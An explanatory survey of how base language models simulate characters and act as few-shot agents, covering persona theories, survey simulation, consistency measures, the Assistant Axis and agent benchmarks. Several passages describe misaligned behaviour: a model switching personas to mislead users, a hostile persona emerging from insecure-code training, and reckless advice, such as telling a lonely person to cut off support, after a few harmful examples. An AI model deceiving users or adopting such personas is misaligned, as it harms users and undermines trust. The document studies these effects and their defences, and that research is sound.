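A text predictor behaves like an agent when the best way to predict its output is to treat the speaker as having beliefs, aims and a style. For example, if the captain in a ship's log believes the ship is sinking, wants to save the cargo and writes in short sentences, a reader can guess a lot about the next entry. The character is steady if the same beliefs, aims and style keep predicting the text as it grows. This definition applies whether or not the model itself believes or wants anything.

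### A prompt as evidence about its writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why a model that has only learned to predict text might behave this way. People's beliefs and desires shape what they intend to say, and so what they write. The model has only the text, but it can predict the rest of a document better if it infers what sort of person is writing. This is the same as the Bayesian account of prompts, except that the model infers the writer instead of the task.

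Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles that didn't identify their authors. Of the articles it then wrote, 31 per cent fitted the first type of author, 33 per cent fitted the second, and 36 per cent fitted only the third. After five tokens, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 per cent accuracy. The network could write consistently as one author even though it had no consistent beliefs as a whole.

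Real models do this less reliably. In one of Andreas's examples, the narrator of a story had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 continued the story by adding that the mother "always made it for me when I was a child".

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop a view similar to one that the pseudonymous writer janus put forward in 2022. They call the base model and its sampling software a simulator, and the characters simulacra. The simulator maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than choosing one at the start, and each new line narrows that distribution. They compare this to improvised theatre, and argue that a base model has no true voice underneath its characters.

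In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic extended this view to tuned assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their theory explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader hostility does not appear. A base model has not had this later training, so the prompt alone has to select the character.

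### Does the character explain everything?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether someone who fully understood the Assistant character could predict everything an AI assistant does. They describe a range of possibilities between two extremes. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the character as a mask. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals at all.

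A simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, a model might have one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could switch to the second character whenever the subject comes up. This would mislead the user, although neither character had lied. The plot could also override the character, for instance if the model is writing about a helpful assistant who slowly becomes corrupt.

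Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think the character explains most of an assistant's behaviour. Later training may mainly bring out what pretraining taught, and adapting an existing character is an easy way for the network to fit the new data. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch became goal-directed without human characters to draw on.

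One experiment compares a tuned model with its base model. The user's message says that a coin will decide between two tasks, such as a dice puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water, and breaks off just before the result. In one version where heads meant the puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's line. Across 50 versions, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent.

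This is modest evidence against hidden preferences in that base model, since it tests only one kind of preference. A more practical objection is that base models predict whole documents, and a character is only part of a document. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, had base models answer interview questions as invented people. Some answers trailed off into web page code, and one credited a website for its hurdy-gurdy sounds. Such a credit is normal at the end of a recording's transcript, though nothing about the interviewee's beliefs would predict it.

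### Hard cases

A base model writes a transcript rather than speaking as one character, so it may write the other person's lines too, as the models with the 2021 assistant prompt did. Kang and colleagues found that base models sometimes repeated the interviewer's question, swapped the speakers' roles, or asked and answered questions of their own. A stop sequence can end the output when the model writes a new speaker label, but not when the interviewee starts asking questions without a new label.

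The effect of typos is harder to judge. A prompt full of them might draw weaker answers because careless documents contain more mistakes of every kind. The closest evidence Andreas discusses comes from changing the speaker instead of the spelling. TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions, gave base GPT-3 three kinds of prompt. About 38 per cent of its answers were true with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. The share rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts supplied facts about the test questions, so GPT-3 could already answer some of the questions it got wrong with the ordinary prompt.

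A simpler explanation is that typos break words into unusual tokens, so the model misreads the question. A tester could separate the two explanations by putting typos only in earlier exchanges and leaving the final question clean. If the answers still got worse, misreading that question could not be the reason. The tester could also compare typos in the user's lines with typos in the character's own lines. The character's typos should do more harm if the model is inferring who is speaking.

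Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how little of a model's character may be fixed in advance. A human player picks an object and keeps it in mind. A model told to think of an object only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones, and no object is chosen until the model has to reveal one. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

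Say that the possible objects after several questions are a horse, an elephant and a cow, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that two versions of the reveal agree is then:

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

At temperature 0 the model would name the horse every time, but this would only hide that it had never chosen an answer. Shanahan and colleagues use the game as an argument and do not report how often the answers change.

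The same thing happens with character details that the prompt leaves out. If the prompt doesn't specify whether the retired nurse has a sister, she may have one in one run and be an only child in the next, and both answers fit the character. In twenty questions, the model can avoid the problem by recording its object in text that the player doesn't see. For a character, the user can write down the important facts before the conversation starts.

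### What holds a character steady

If a prompt is evidence about who is speaking, keeping the model in one character requires a prompt that makes most other speakers implausible. Shanahan and colleagues compare the usual dialogue prompt to a play script, in which the name before each line identifies the speaker for the model.

The type of document matters because it determines who is likely to speak and for how long. An interviewee can talk about themselves for pages, whereas a stranger may reply at any moment on a forum. Even a tuned model can lose its character without its usual chat format. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the text as part of a data file for a programming notebook.

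Each consistent turn gives the model more evidence of the character, and a life story supplies much of that evidence before the conversation starts. Some prompts also repeat a reminder. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) reproduces survey prompts in which a line before each question tells the model to answer "keeping in mind your previous answers". The reminder adds little text, but its separate effect is unknown.

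### Life stories tested against real surveys

The most thorough tests of character prompts on base models use long life stories, or backstories. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, used them to simulate people who had answered surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation:

1. They had a language model answer "Tell me about yourself" many times at a temperature of 1, and collected about 10,000 life stories.
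2. They put each story in a prompt and asked about the narrator's age, income, education and so on. They repeated each question to estimate the probability of every answer.
3. They matched each real respondent to a story. The score for a match was the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator had each of the respondent's traits.
4. They added the respondent's traits to the story and asked the survey questions in order, keeping all the earlier answers in the prompt.

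They compared these prompts with two short descriptions of the respondent, one written as a biography and one as a list of questions and answers about traits. Their main measure was the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of real and simulated answers, which measures how much probability would have to move between the answer options, and how far, to make them match.

They also used Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether people's answers to related questions go together:

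α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σ²)

Here k is the number of questions, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to question i, and σ² is the variance of people's total scores. Alpha is close to 0 when answers to different questions are unrelated, and approaches 1 when everyone who scores high on one question also scores high on the others.

The table gives the results for the base model Llama 3 70B. For the distances, the last column compares random halves of the real respondents, which shows the best score a simulation could reasonably be expected to reach.

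| Survey and measure | Biography | Trait list | Life story | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine, distance | 0.254 | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Food and medicine, alpha | 0.673 | 0.681 | 0.708 | 0.784 |
| Politics, distance | 0.348 | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| Politics, alpha | 0.588 | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.641 |
| AI and human enhancement, distance | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.288 | 0.081 |
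| AI and human enhancement, alpha | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.744 | 0.830 |

Life stories came closest to the human figures on every row, but they closed only 4 to 14 per cent of the distance between the better short description and real people. Moon and colleagues also say that life stories consistently did better with Mixtral 8x22B, another base model, but in their own figures the short biography came closer to real people than the same kind of life story on two of the three surveys.

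A story also has to fit the traits that go with it. When Moon and colleagues paired respondents' traits with randomly chosen stories, Llama's distance on the food and medicine survey rose to 0.270, which was worse than with either short description, so a long story that doesn't match the person seems to be worse than no story.

### Longer and more consistent stories

Kang and colleagues made the stories longer by having base models answer a series of interview questions, with all the earlier questions and answers in the prompt. A tuned model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones, included stray code, repeated questions or swapped speakers, and the base model then tried again. Stories averaged 598 words with one question and 2,107 with ten.

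They tested the stories on surveys about how American Democrats and Republicans see each other. On one of these, the base model Mistral Small gave these distances from the human answers:

| Prompt | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| List of traits | 0.174 | 0.215 |
| Life story from Moon and colleagues' method | 0.103 | 0.137 |
| Interview | 0.080 | 0.136 |

Nearly all of the improvement for Republicans came from having a story, and the interview added almost nothing. With the Qwen2.5 72B base model, the older stories were clearly better for Republicans, at 0.083 compared with 0.140.

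In a separate experiment with Mistral Small, the critic's consistency filtering made a larger difference, reducing the distance by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. Some of that gain may have come from removing stray code and other rubbish, since the experiment did not separately test the effect of removing contradictions. Longer stories also reduced the distance. Other researchers have adopted the interview method, for example in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), and *Anamnesis* (2026) offers an open platform for running surveys on characters with life stories.

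A set of characters can also be too uniform. Kang and colleagues tested a method in which the tuned model GPT-4o read expert-style summaries of each character before reasoning about the answer. For ratings of Democrats, the average gap between the parties was 1.26 points, fairly close to the human gap of 1.63. But the simulated gap equalled 3.63 standard deviations, compared with 2.21 for the human gap, which means the simulated people varied less than half as much as real ones.

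This comparison changed both the model and the method, so it doesn't show that tuning caused the uniformity. But it fits the argument in Kang's 2026 dissertation that base models are better suited to simulating people because tuning suppresses the variety of human writing. To control the base model's lapses, Kang proposes "tandem models", in which a base model writes several replies and a tuned model picks one. The tuned model doesn't rewrite anything, so it can reject out-of-character replies without adding its own voice.

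### Measuring steadiness

Matching a survey shows that a group of characters is realistic on average. It doesn't show that any one of them stays the same, so that needs its own tests. The simplest is to ask the same question in several separate runs. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, score the answers by their entropy:

entropy score = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

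Here p(x) is the share of answers with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. A score of 0 means the answers always agree, and 1 means they are spread evenly. A character who seems happy in four runs and sad in one scores 0.72.

Reusens and colleagues also gave five instruction-tuned models a character in the system prompt and had them fill in questionnaires, write essays and social media posts, answer single questions and hold short conversations. On a scale where 0 is perfectly steady, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.07 for happy and sad characters, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personalities and 0.40 for political views. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.00 on happiness but 0.70 on politics, so steadiness in one trait is a poor predictor of steadiness in another.

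The political scores look worse partly because the method treats a neutral answer as a random choice. A socialist asked about music who doesn't mention politics would count as inconsistent. The average can also miss inconsistency, because Reusens and colleagues calculate the entropy within each task before averaging. A character who was always left-wing in questionnaires and always right-wing in essays would score 0, which means perfectly consistent. A tester should therefore compare the answers themselves across tasks.

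Counting contradictions catches errors that repeated questions miss. Kang and colleagues give the example of someone who grew up in California but later claims to have always lived in another state. A tester could have the critic count such answers instead of rejecting them. The counts are only comparable between texts of similar length, because the number of pairs of answers that could conflict grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 780 for forty.

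### The Assistant Axis

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also look for drift before it is obvious in the text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three instruction-tuned models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged each model's internal states over its answers in each role, and over its answers as a normal assistant. They then subtracted the average across roles from the assistant average to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how closely the model's state resembles its usual state as an assistant.

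They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In a separate test, harmful answers tended to follow more often when the preceding reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

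The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, but about 10 per cent of the variation in the change from the previous reply. In these models, the latest message therefore seems to matter more than where the character was before. This is a reason to put reminders close to the next reply as well as at the start.

Lu and colleagues could also hold a model in place with a method they call activation capping:

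h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the internal state, v is a unit vector along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2 and the state's position along the axis is 0.5, the formula raises it to 2. A position already above 2 stays the same. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers by assigning a role, capping cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering their scores on four tests of ability.

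All the drift and capping results come from tuned models. To see what the axis means in base models, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions' internal states. When the base models completed openings such as "My job is to", moving towards the assistant end made them describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The base models therefore represented helpful human characters along this direction before any training to be an AI assistant.

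The axis would not be much use for checking whether the model is still in character as the ship's captain, since it only measures resemblance to an assistant. A user would need to build a new direction from passages in which the captain is clearly in character and check that movement along it matches changes in the text.

### When a few bad examples change the whole character

Consistent past turns can also keep a model in a bad character. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that harmful examples on one narrow subject in the prompt could lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated ones. Researchers had already seen this effect, called emergent misalignment, after fine-tuning.

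Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much the way a prompt presents its examples affects the model's replies. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a tuned model, eight reckless answers about either money or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions. The answers appeared either as the assistant's own earlier replies or as documents to consult. A judge model counted a reply as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

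Misaligned replies were 30.0 percentage points more common with the financial examples, and 31.6 points more common with the sports ones, when the bad answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies rather than as documents. The effect extended to 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. On these, the model gave misaligned replies 28.6 per cent of the time when the financial examples appeared as its earlier replies, and 1.1 per cent of the time when they appeared as documents. In one case, the model told a lonely person who had moved abroad that they should cut off their social support.

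An instruction to continue in the same style had an even larger effect:

| Presentation of the eight financial answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Same documents, with an instruction to continue their style | 68.0% |

In a related test, safe answers of the same length produced no misaligned replies, even with the instruction. Misaligned replies therefore required both the harmful content and some sign that the model should continue in the same way.

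The effect varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, with a 10.9-point gap for the financial examples. Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect, and only with examples of false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Smaller open Qwen and Mistral models, also instruction-tuned, showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. With Gemini, the financial examples worked best in groups of two to eight, and longer prompts led to more refusals.

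The persona selection model offers a natural explanation, since someone who gives reckless advice about money is more likely to give reckless advice about loneliness. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of the same pattern. Instruction-following explains the results well when the prompt included an instruction to continue a style, but less completely when the examples came without one.

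Liu and colleagues did not test base models, which might be more vulnerable because they treat every few-shot prompt as text to continue and have had no training to refuse. The best defence in the study was a system message that labelled the bad answers as untrusted evidence, which cut misaligned replies from between 40 and 56 per cent to 0 out of 105 in each of four tests. This defence may not work on a base model, which has not learned to give a system message special authority and would treat the warning as one more line in the document. It is safer to remove any example that the intended character would not have written.

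## Multi-step tasks and tool use from a few examples

A base model only writes text, so to search a website or repair software it needs a program that carries out the actions it writes. The prompt shows a few complete records of earlier tasks, and the model continues the record of a new one. After each action, the program adds the result to the text. Researchers call a model used this way an agent.

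### Worked reasoning in the prompt

The method grew out of chain-of-thought demonstrations, which show the reasoning that leads to an answer as well as the answer:

```
Q: A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many are left?
A: Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls. 24 - 9 = 15. The answer is 15.
```

A model that imitates this layout writes the 24 before the 15, so it can predict the answer from a result already in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the base model PaLM 540B eight such demonstrations. The model achieved the best score at the time on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, ahead of a fine-tuned GPT-3 that had a second model to check its answers.

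Written reasoning doesn't help much when the model has a fact wrong, because nothing in the text corrects it.

### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, added actions to the reasoning. Here is a short record in their style:

```
Question: Which opened first, Tower Bridge or the Eiffel Tower?
Thought: I need both opening dates. I'll start with Tower Bridge.
Action: search[Tower Bridge]
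Observation: Tower Bridge is a bridge in London. It opened in 1894.
Thought: Now I need the date for the Eiffel Tower.
Action: search[Eiffel Tower]
Observation: The Eiffel Tower is a tower in Paris. It opened in 1889.
Thought: 1889 is earlier than 1894, so the Eiffel Tower opened first.
Action: finish[Eiffel Tower]
```

To answer a new question, the program repeats these steps:

1. It gives the model the example records, the new question and everything written so far.
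2. The model writes a thought and an action, and the program stops it there.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result as an observation.
4. It runs the model again, until the model writes a "finish" action or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Yao and colleagues tested this mainly on PaLM 540B. ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household tasks, such as finding a paper and examining it under a desk lamp, and a game can take more than 50 steps. Each prompt contained two example records of the same type of task. The model succeeded in 71 per cent of 134 games with the best of six sets of examples, 57 per cent on average and 48 per cent with the worst. With the best prompt without thoughts, it succeeded in 45 per cent. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert records for each type of task, succeeded in 37 per cent. The 71 per cent figure is biased upward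 because the researchers picked the best set by its score on the test games, but the model beat BUTLER even with the worst set.

In WebShop, the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. With one example record that included thoughts, PaLM bought a fully suitable product 40.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.1 per cent without the thoughts. A model trained on 1,012 human records succeeded 29.1 per cent of the time, and human experts succeeded 59.6 per cent of the time.

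The results were weaker on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages. With six examples, ReAct got 27.4 per cent right, slightly fewer than chain-of-thought prompting at 29.4. The researchers read about 50 wrong answers from each method and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
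| Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer, worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

Looking up facts removed the largest source of error, but the stricter format caused more reasoning errors. Without fine-tuning, ReAct also needed a large model. On HotpotQA, it was the worst of four prompting methods with the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, but it became the best of the four once the researchers fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful records.

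### Planning for a robot

A robot can't carry out an arbitrary sentence. Asked to help with a spilled drink, a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore didn't let PaLM 540B write its actions freely. Their system, SayCan, gave it example plans in the prompt and had it score a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". The robot then carried out the skill with the highest value of:

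P(skill description | instruction and steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current situation)

A separate model estimated the second probability from the robot's camera images. Suppose PaLM gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, but there is no sponge in view, so the chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan 84 per cent of the time and the robot completed the task 74 per cent of the time. Without the second probability, it chose a correct plan 67 per cent of the time. Most failures on the longest tasks came from PaLM ending the plan too early, for example after bringing only one of two objects.

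### Where base models go wrong

Developers now train their agents to use tools, so tuned agents don't need example records. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Before They Can Solve* that the tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves 80.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software. When they ran the base version without example steps, it solved none.

The base version probably failed at operating the tools rather than at programming. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) got six other base models to work on such tasks with ASAP, a framework that makes up for several of their typical failures.

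The most basic failure is that the model invents the observation. In every example record, an observation follows each action, so a base model that has written "search[Tower Bridge]" will also write the search result, and then reason from a date it made up. A stop sequence prevents this. ASAP stops the model at the tag that closes a command, runs the command and inserts the real output.

Base models also break the action format. Qin and colleagues tried four formats on 100 SWE-bench problems, with three runs each. The table gives the average percentage solved.

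| Format of the record | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base | MiMo-V2.5 base |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Markdown (plain text with headings) | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| XML (tags around every part) | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Markdown, with XML tags for commands and results | 33.0 | 42.0 |

JSON may perform so badly because it requires special codes for every quotation mark and line break inside a command. The best-performing format looks more like ordinary technical documents.

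Format errors add up over a long task. The software could read 88.8 per cent of turns from an early checkpoint of the team's own 30-billion-weight model, and 99.4 per cent from a later one. If errors were independent, the chance of getting through 30 turns without an unreadable one would be about 3 per cent for the early checkpoint and 84 per cent for the later one. Constrained output can remove format errors altogether, either by blocking every token that would break the format or by scoring a fixed list of actions, as SayCan does. The resulting action is always valid but may not be sensible, and a fixed list is little use when the action can be any computer command.

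Looping was a frequent error in ReAct, where PaLM repeated its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding was the cause. A higher temperature may help, but each repetition also makes the next one more likely, because the record contains a pattern to copy. A repetition penalty would also penalise the labels and tags. ASAP samples at a temperature of 0.7, blocks the first repeated action, adds a hint to try something else, and ends the run if the model loops again. In a sample of 300 runs per model, this rule ended 3 per cent of Qwen's runs and 8 per cent of MiMo's.

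Some base models also mark the task as finished before they have changed any code. ASAP rejects the first such attempt with a one-line hint. Even so, Qwen left the code unchanged in 23 per cent of its runs and MiMo in 35 per cent.

The model may also copy details from the examples. If the soap is in a cabinet in both example records, the model may search the cabinets first in a house where the soap is beside the bath. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct's success on ALFWorld came mainly from the close similarity between the examples and the task, and finds that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could reduce that success. The obvious remedy is to write new examples for each type of task. They should differ from one another in places, names and outcomes, so that only the procedure stays constant, and at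 least one should include a failed search.

Finally, the model can drift as the record grows. Long observations push the goal and the examples far back, and a mistaken thought stays in the record. Thoughts that restate the goal and track progress help. Without thoughts, PaLM often lost track of the game state in ALFWorld. When the thoughts could mention only the goal and the current subgoal, the best score fell from 71 to 53 per cent. The program can also shorten old observations and limit the number of steps, and a person can edit the record. In one failing game, removing a false sentence from one thought and adding hints to another was enough for the model to complete the task.

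### Success on every run

A user can't tell from an average success rate whether an agent will succeed again on a task it has done once. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. This measure suits jobs such as changing a customer's booking, where every attempt needs to succeed. The older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, suits problems where a test can identify a successful attempt.

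If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of runs on every task, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Another agent might always succeed on half the tasks and succeed 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90 per cent, but its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58 per cent. The second agent is easier to manage because it fails only on tasks that a user can identify.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and calculates:

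pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For a task with 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, the first formula gives C(9, 8)/C(10, 8) = 9/45, or 0.20, and the simpler formula (c/n)^k gives 0.43. If the true success rate is 90 per cent, the correct value is 0.43, but the simpler formula is too high on average. Ten runs of such a task will sometimes all succeed, and then both formulas give 1. Over many repetitions, the first formula averages 0.43 and the simpler one averages 0.55.

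*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran tuned agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and used the simpler formula. That formula gave GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75 per cent, but the model succeeded on all 20 runs for only 44 tasks, or 8.7 per cent.

The same tests show that current tuned agents can solve many tasks that they do not solve reliably. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 per cent of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra was second on pass^20, with 46.9 per cent, although it was fifth on average success, with 58.3 per cent.

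In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61 per cent of the retail tasks in τ-bench, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25 per cent. If every task had a 61 per cent chance of success on each attempt, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. A user comparing two prompts can sort tasks the same way and see which ones change groups.

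### Base models on agent tasks in 2026

There is little evidence on base models. ASAP is the main test that runs several of them repeatedly on whole tasks. The table gives its results on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent, with eight runs per problem. The last column is pass^8, calculated from the number of problems each model solved in all eight runs.

| Base model | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved all eight times |
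|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 3.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 |

These runs used SWE-agent, a program that connects a model to the software it has to repair. Qwen3.5-9B solved 16 problems on all eight runs with SWE-agent and 51 with OpenHands, another such program. The surrounding program can therefore affect reliability as much as the choice of model does.

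The models also had more help than a few-shot prompt normally gives. Each run began with three steps that a tuned model had taken on the same problem. The researchers checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution, but the steps could still point to relevant files. Removing them lowered Qwen3.5-35B's success rate on the sample of 100 problems from 33 to 24 per cent, and MiMo's from 42 to 28. The researchers didn't test steps from other problems, which would have shown the format without helping with the task, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the format from the effect of that help.

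The 24 per cent is close to the 20.2 per cent that Yu and colleagues measured for the same Qwen model without example steps. The other five base models in their test scored zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that Qwen had already seen agent-style text in training. This is plausible, since developers now include agent records in the late stages of pretraining. In the ASAP team's own model, success rose from 10.2 to 27.3 per cent over the stage that introduced such records. That stage also lengthened the training texts from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the records may not explain the whole gain. A base model in the strict sense, trained without instruction data or agent records, would probably do much worse than the best models in the table.

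Tuned versions did better mainly at correcting and finishing their work. After a failed test, the Qwen3.5-35B base model made a valid new edit 32 per cent of the time, and its tuned version did so 64 per cent of the time. MiMo formally submitted its work in 27 per cent of runs before tuning and 89 per cent after, and its success rate rose from 37.7 to 74.0 per cent. The tuned models ran without ASAP's format and hints, so the comparison is only approximate.

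### Choosing a checkpoint before tuning

Laboratories test base models on agent tasks mostly to decide which checkpoint is worth expensive tuning. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) turned records of successful agents into multiple-choice and completion questions, mostly with three demonstrations. They considered whole tasks infeasible for base models, a view that ASAP later contradicted. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes tracking bits per byte on agent records that the model had not seen in training.

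Yu and colleagues look for the decisive step in a successful record, the first step after which the software passes its tests. They then test a base model at that point by measuring the probability it gives to the successful action, having it choose between that action and others that failed, or letting it continue by itself and checking the result. The table shows how closely various tests' rankings of ten base models matched the ranking of their tuned versions on SWE-bench Verified, where 1 means the same order.

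| Test of the base model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Probability of the decisive action | 0.96 |
| Carrying on from that point, 32 attempts | 0.95 |
| APTBench, software questions | 0.88 |
| Choosing the decisive action | 0.87 |
| RepoBench (completing code in a larger project) | 0.83 |
| MBPP (writing short functions) | 0.09 |
| HumanEval (writing short functions) | −0.39 |

Ten models are too few to separate the top five tests. Yu and colleagues also compared several versions of their own tests on these same models, so the versions they kept may look better than they are. But the short programming tests did strikingly badly, which suggests that skill at writing a single function is a poor guide to how well a model will do as an agent.

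A high correlation doesn't prove that a test's questions are sound. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of APTBench's software questions with automated review and judged 43 per cent invalid, usually because the official answer was wrong or another option was equally good. In one question, two options had identical wording but only one counted as correct.

Running whole tasks can mislead a developer too. When Yu and colleagues tested six base models without example steps, Qwen3.5-35B ranked first, but its tuned version ranked only fourth. ASAP did better in a small check, where four base models kept the same order after identical fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. That training raised Qwen3-30B's score from 7.4 to 19.6 per cent but Qwen3.5-35B's only from 34.2 to 37.5 per cent, so the stronger model could already do most of what the training would have taught it.
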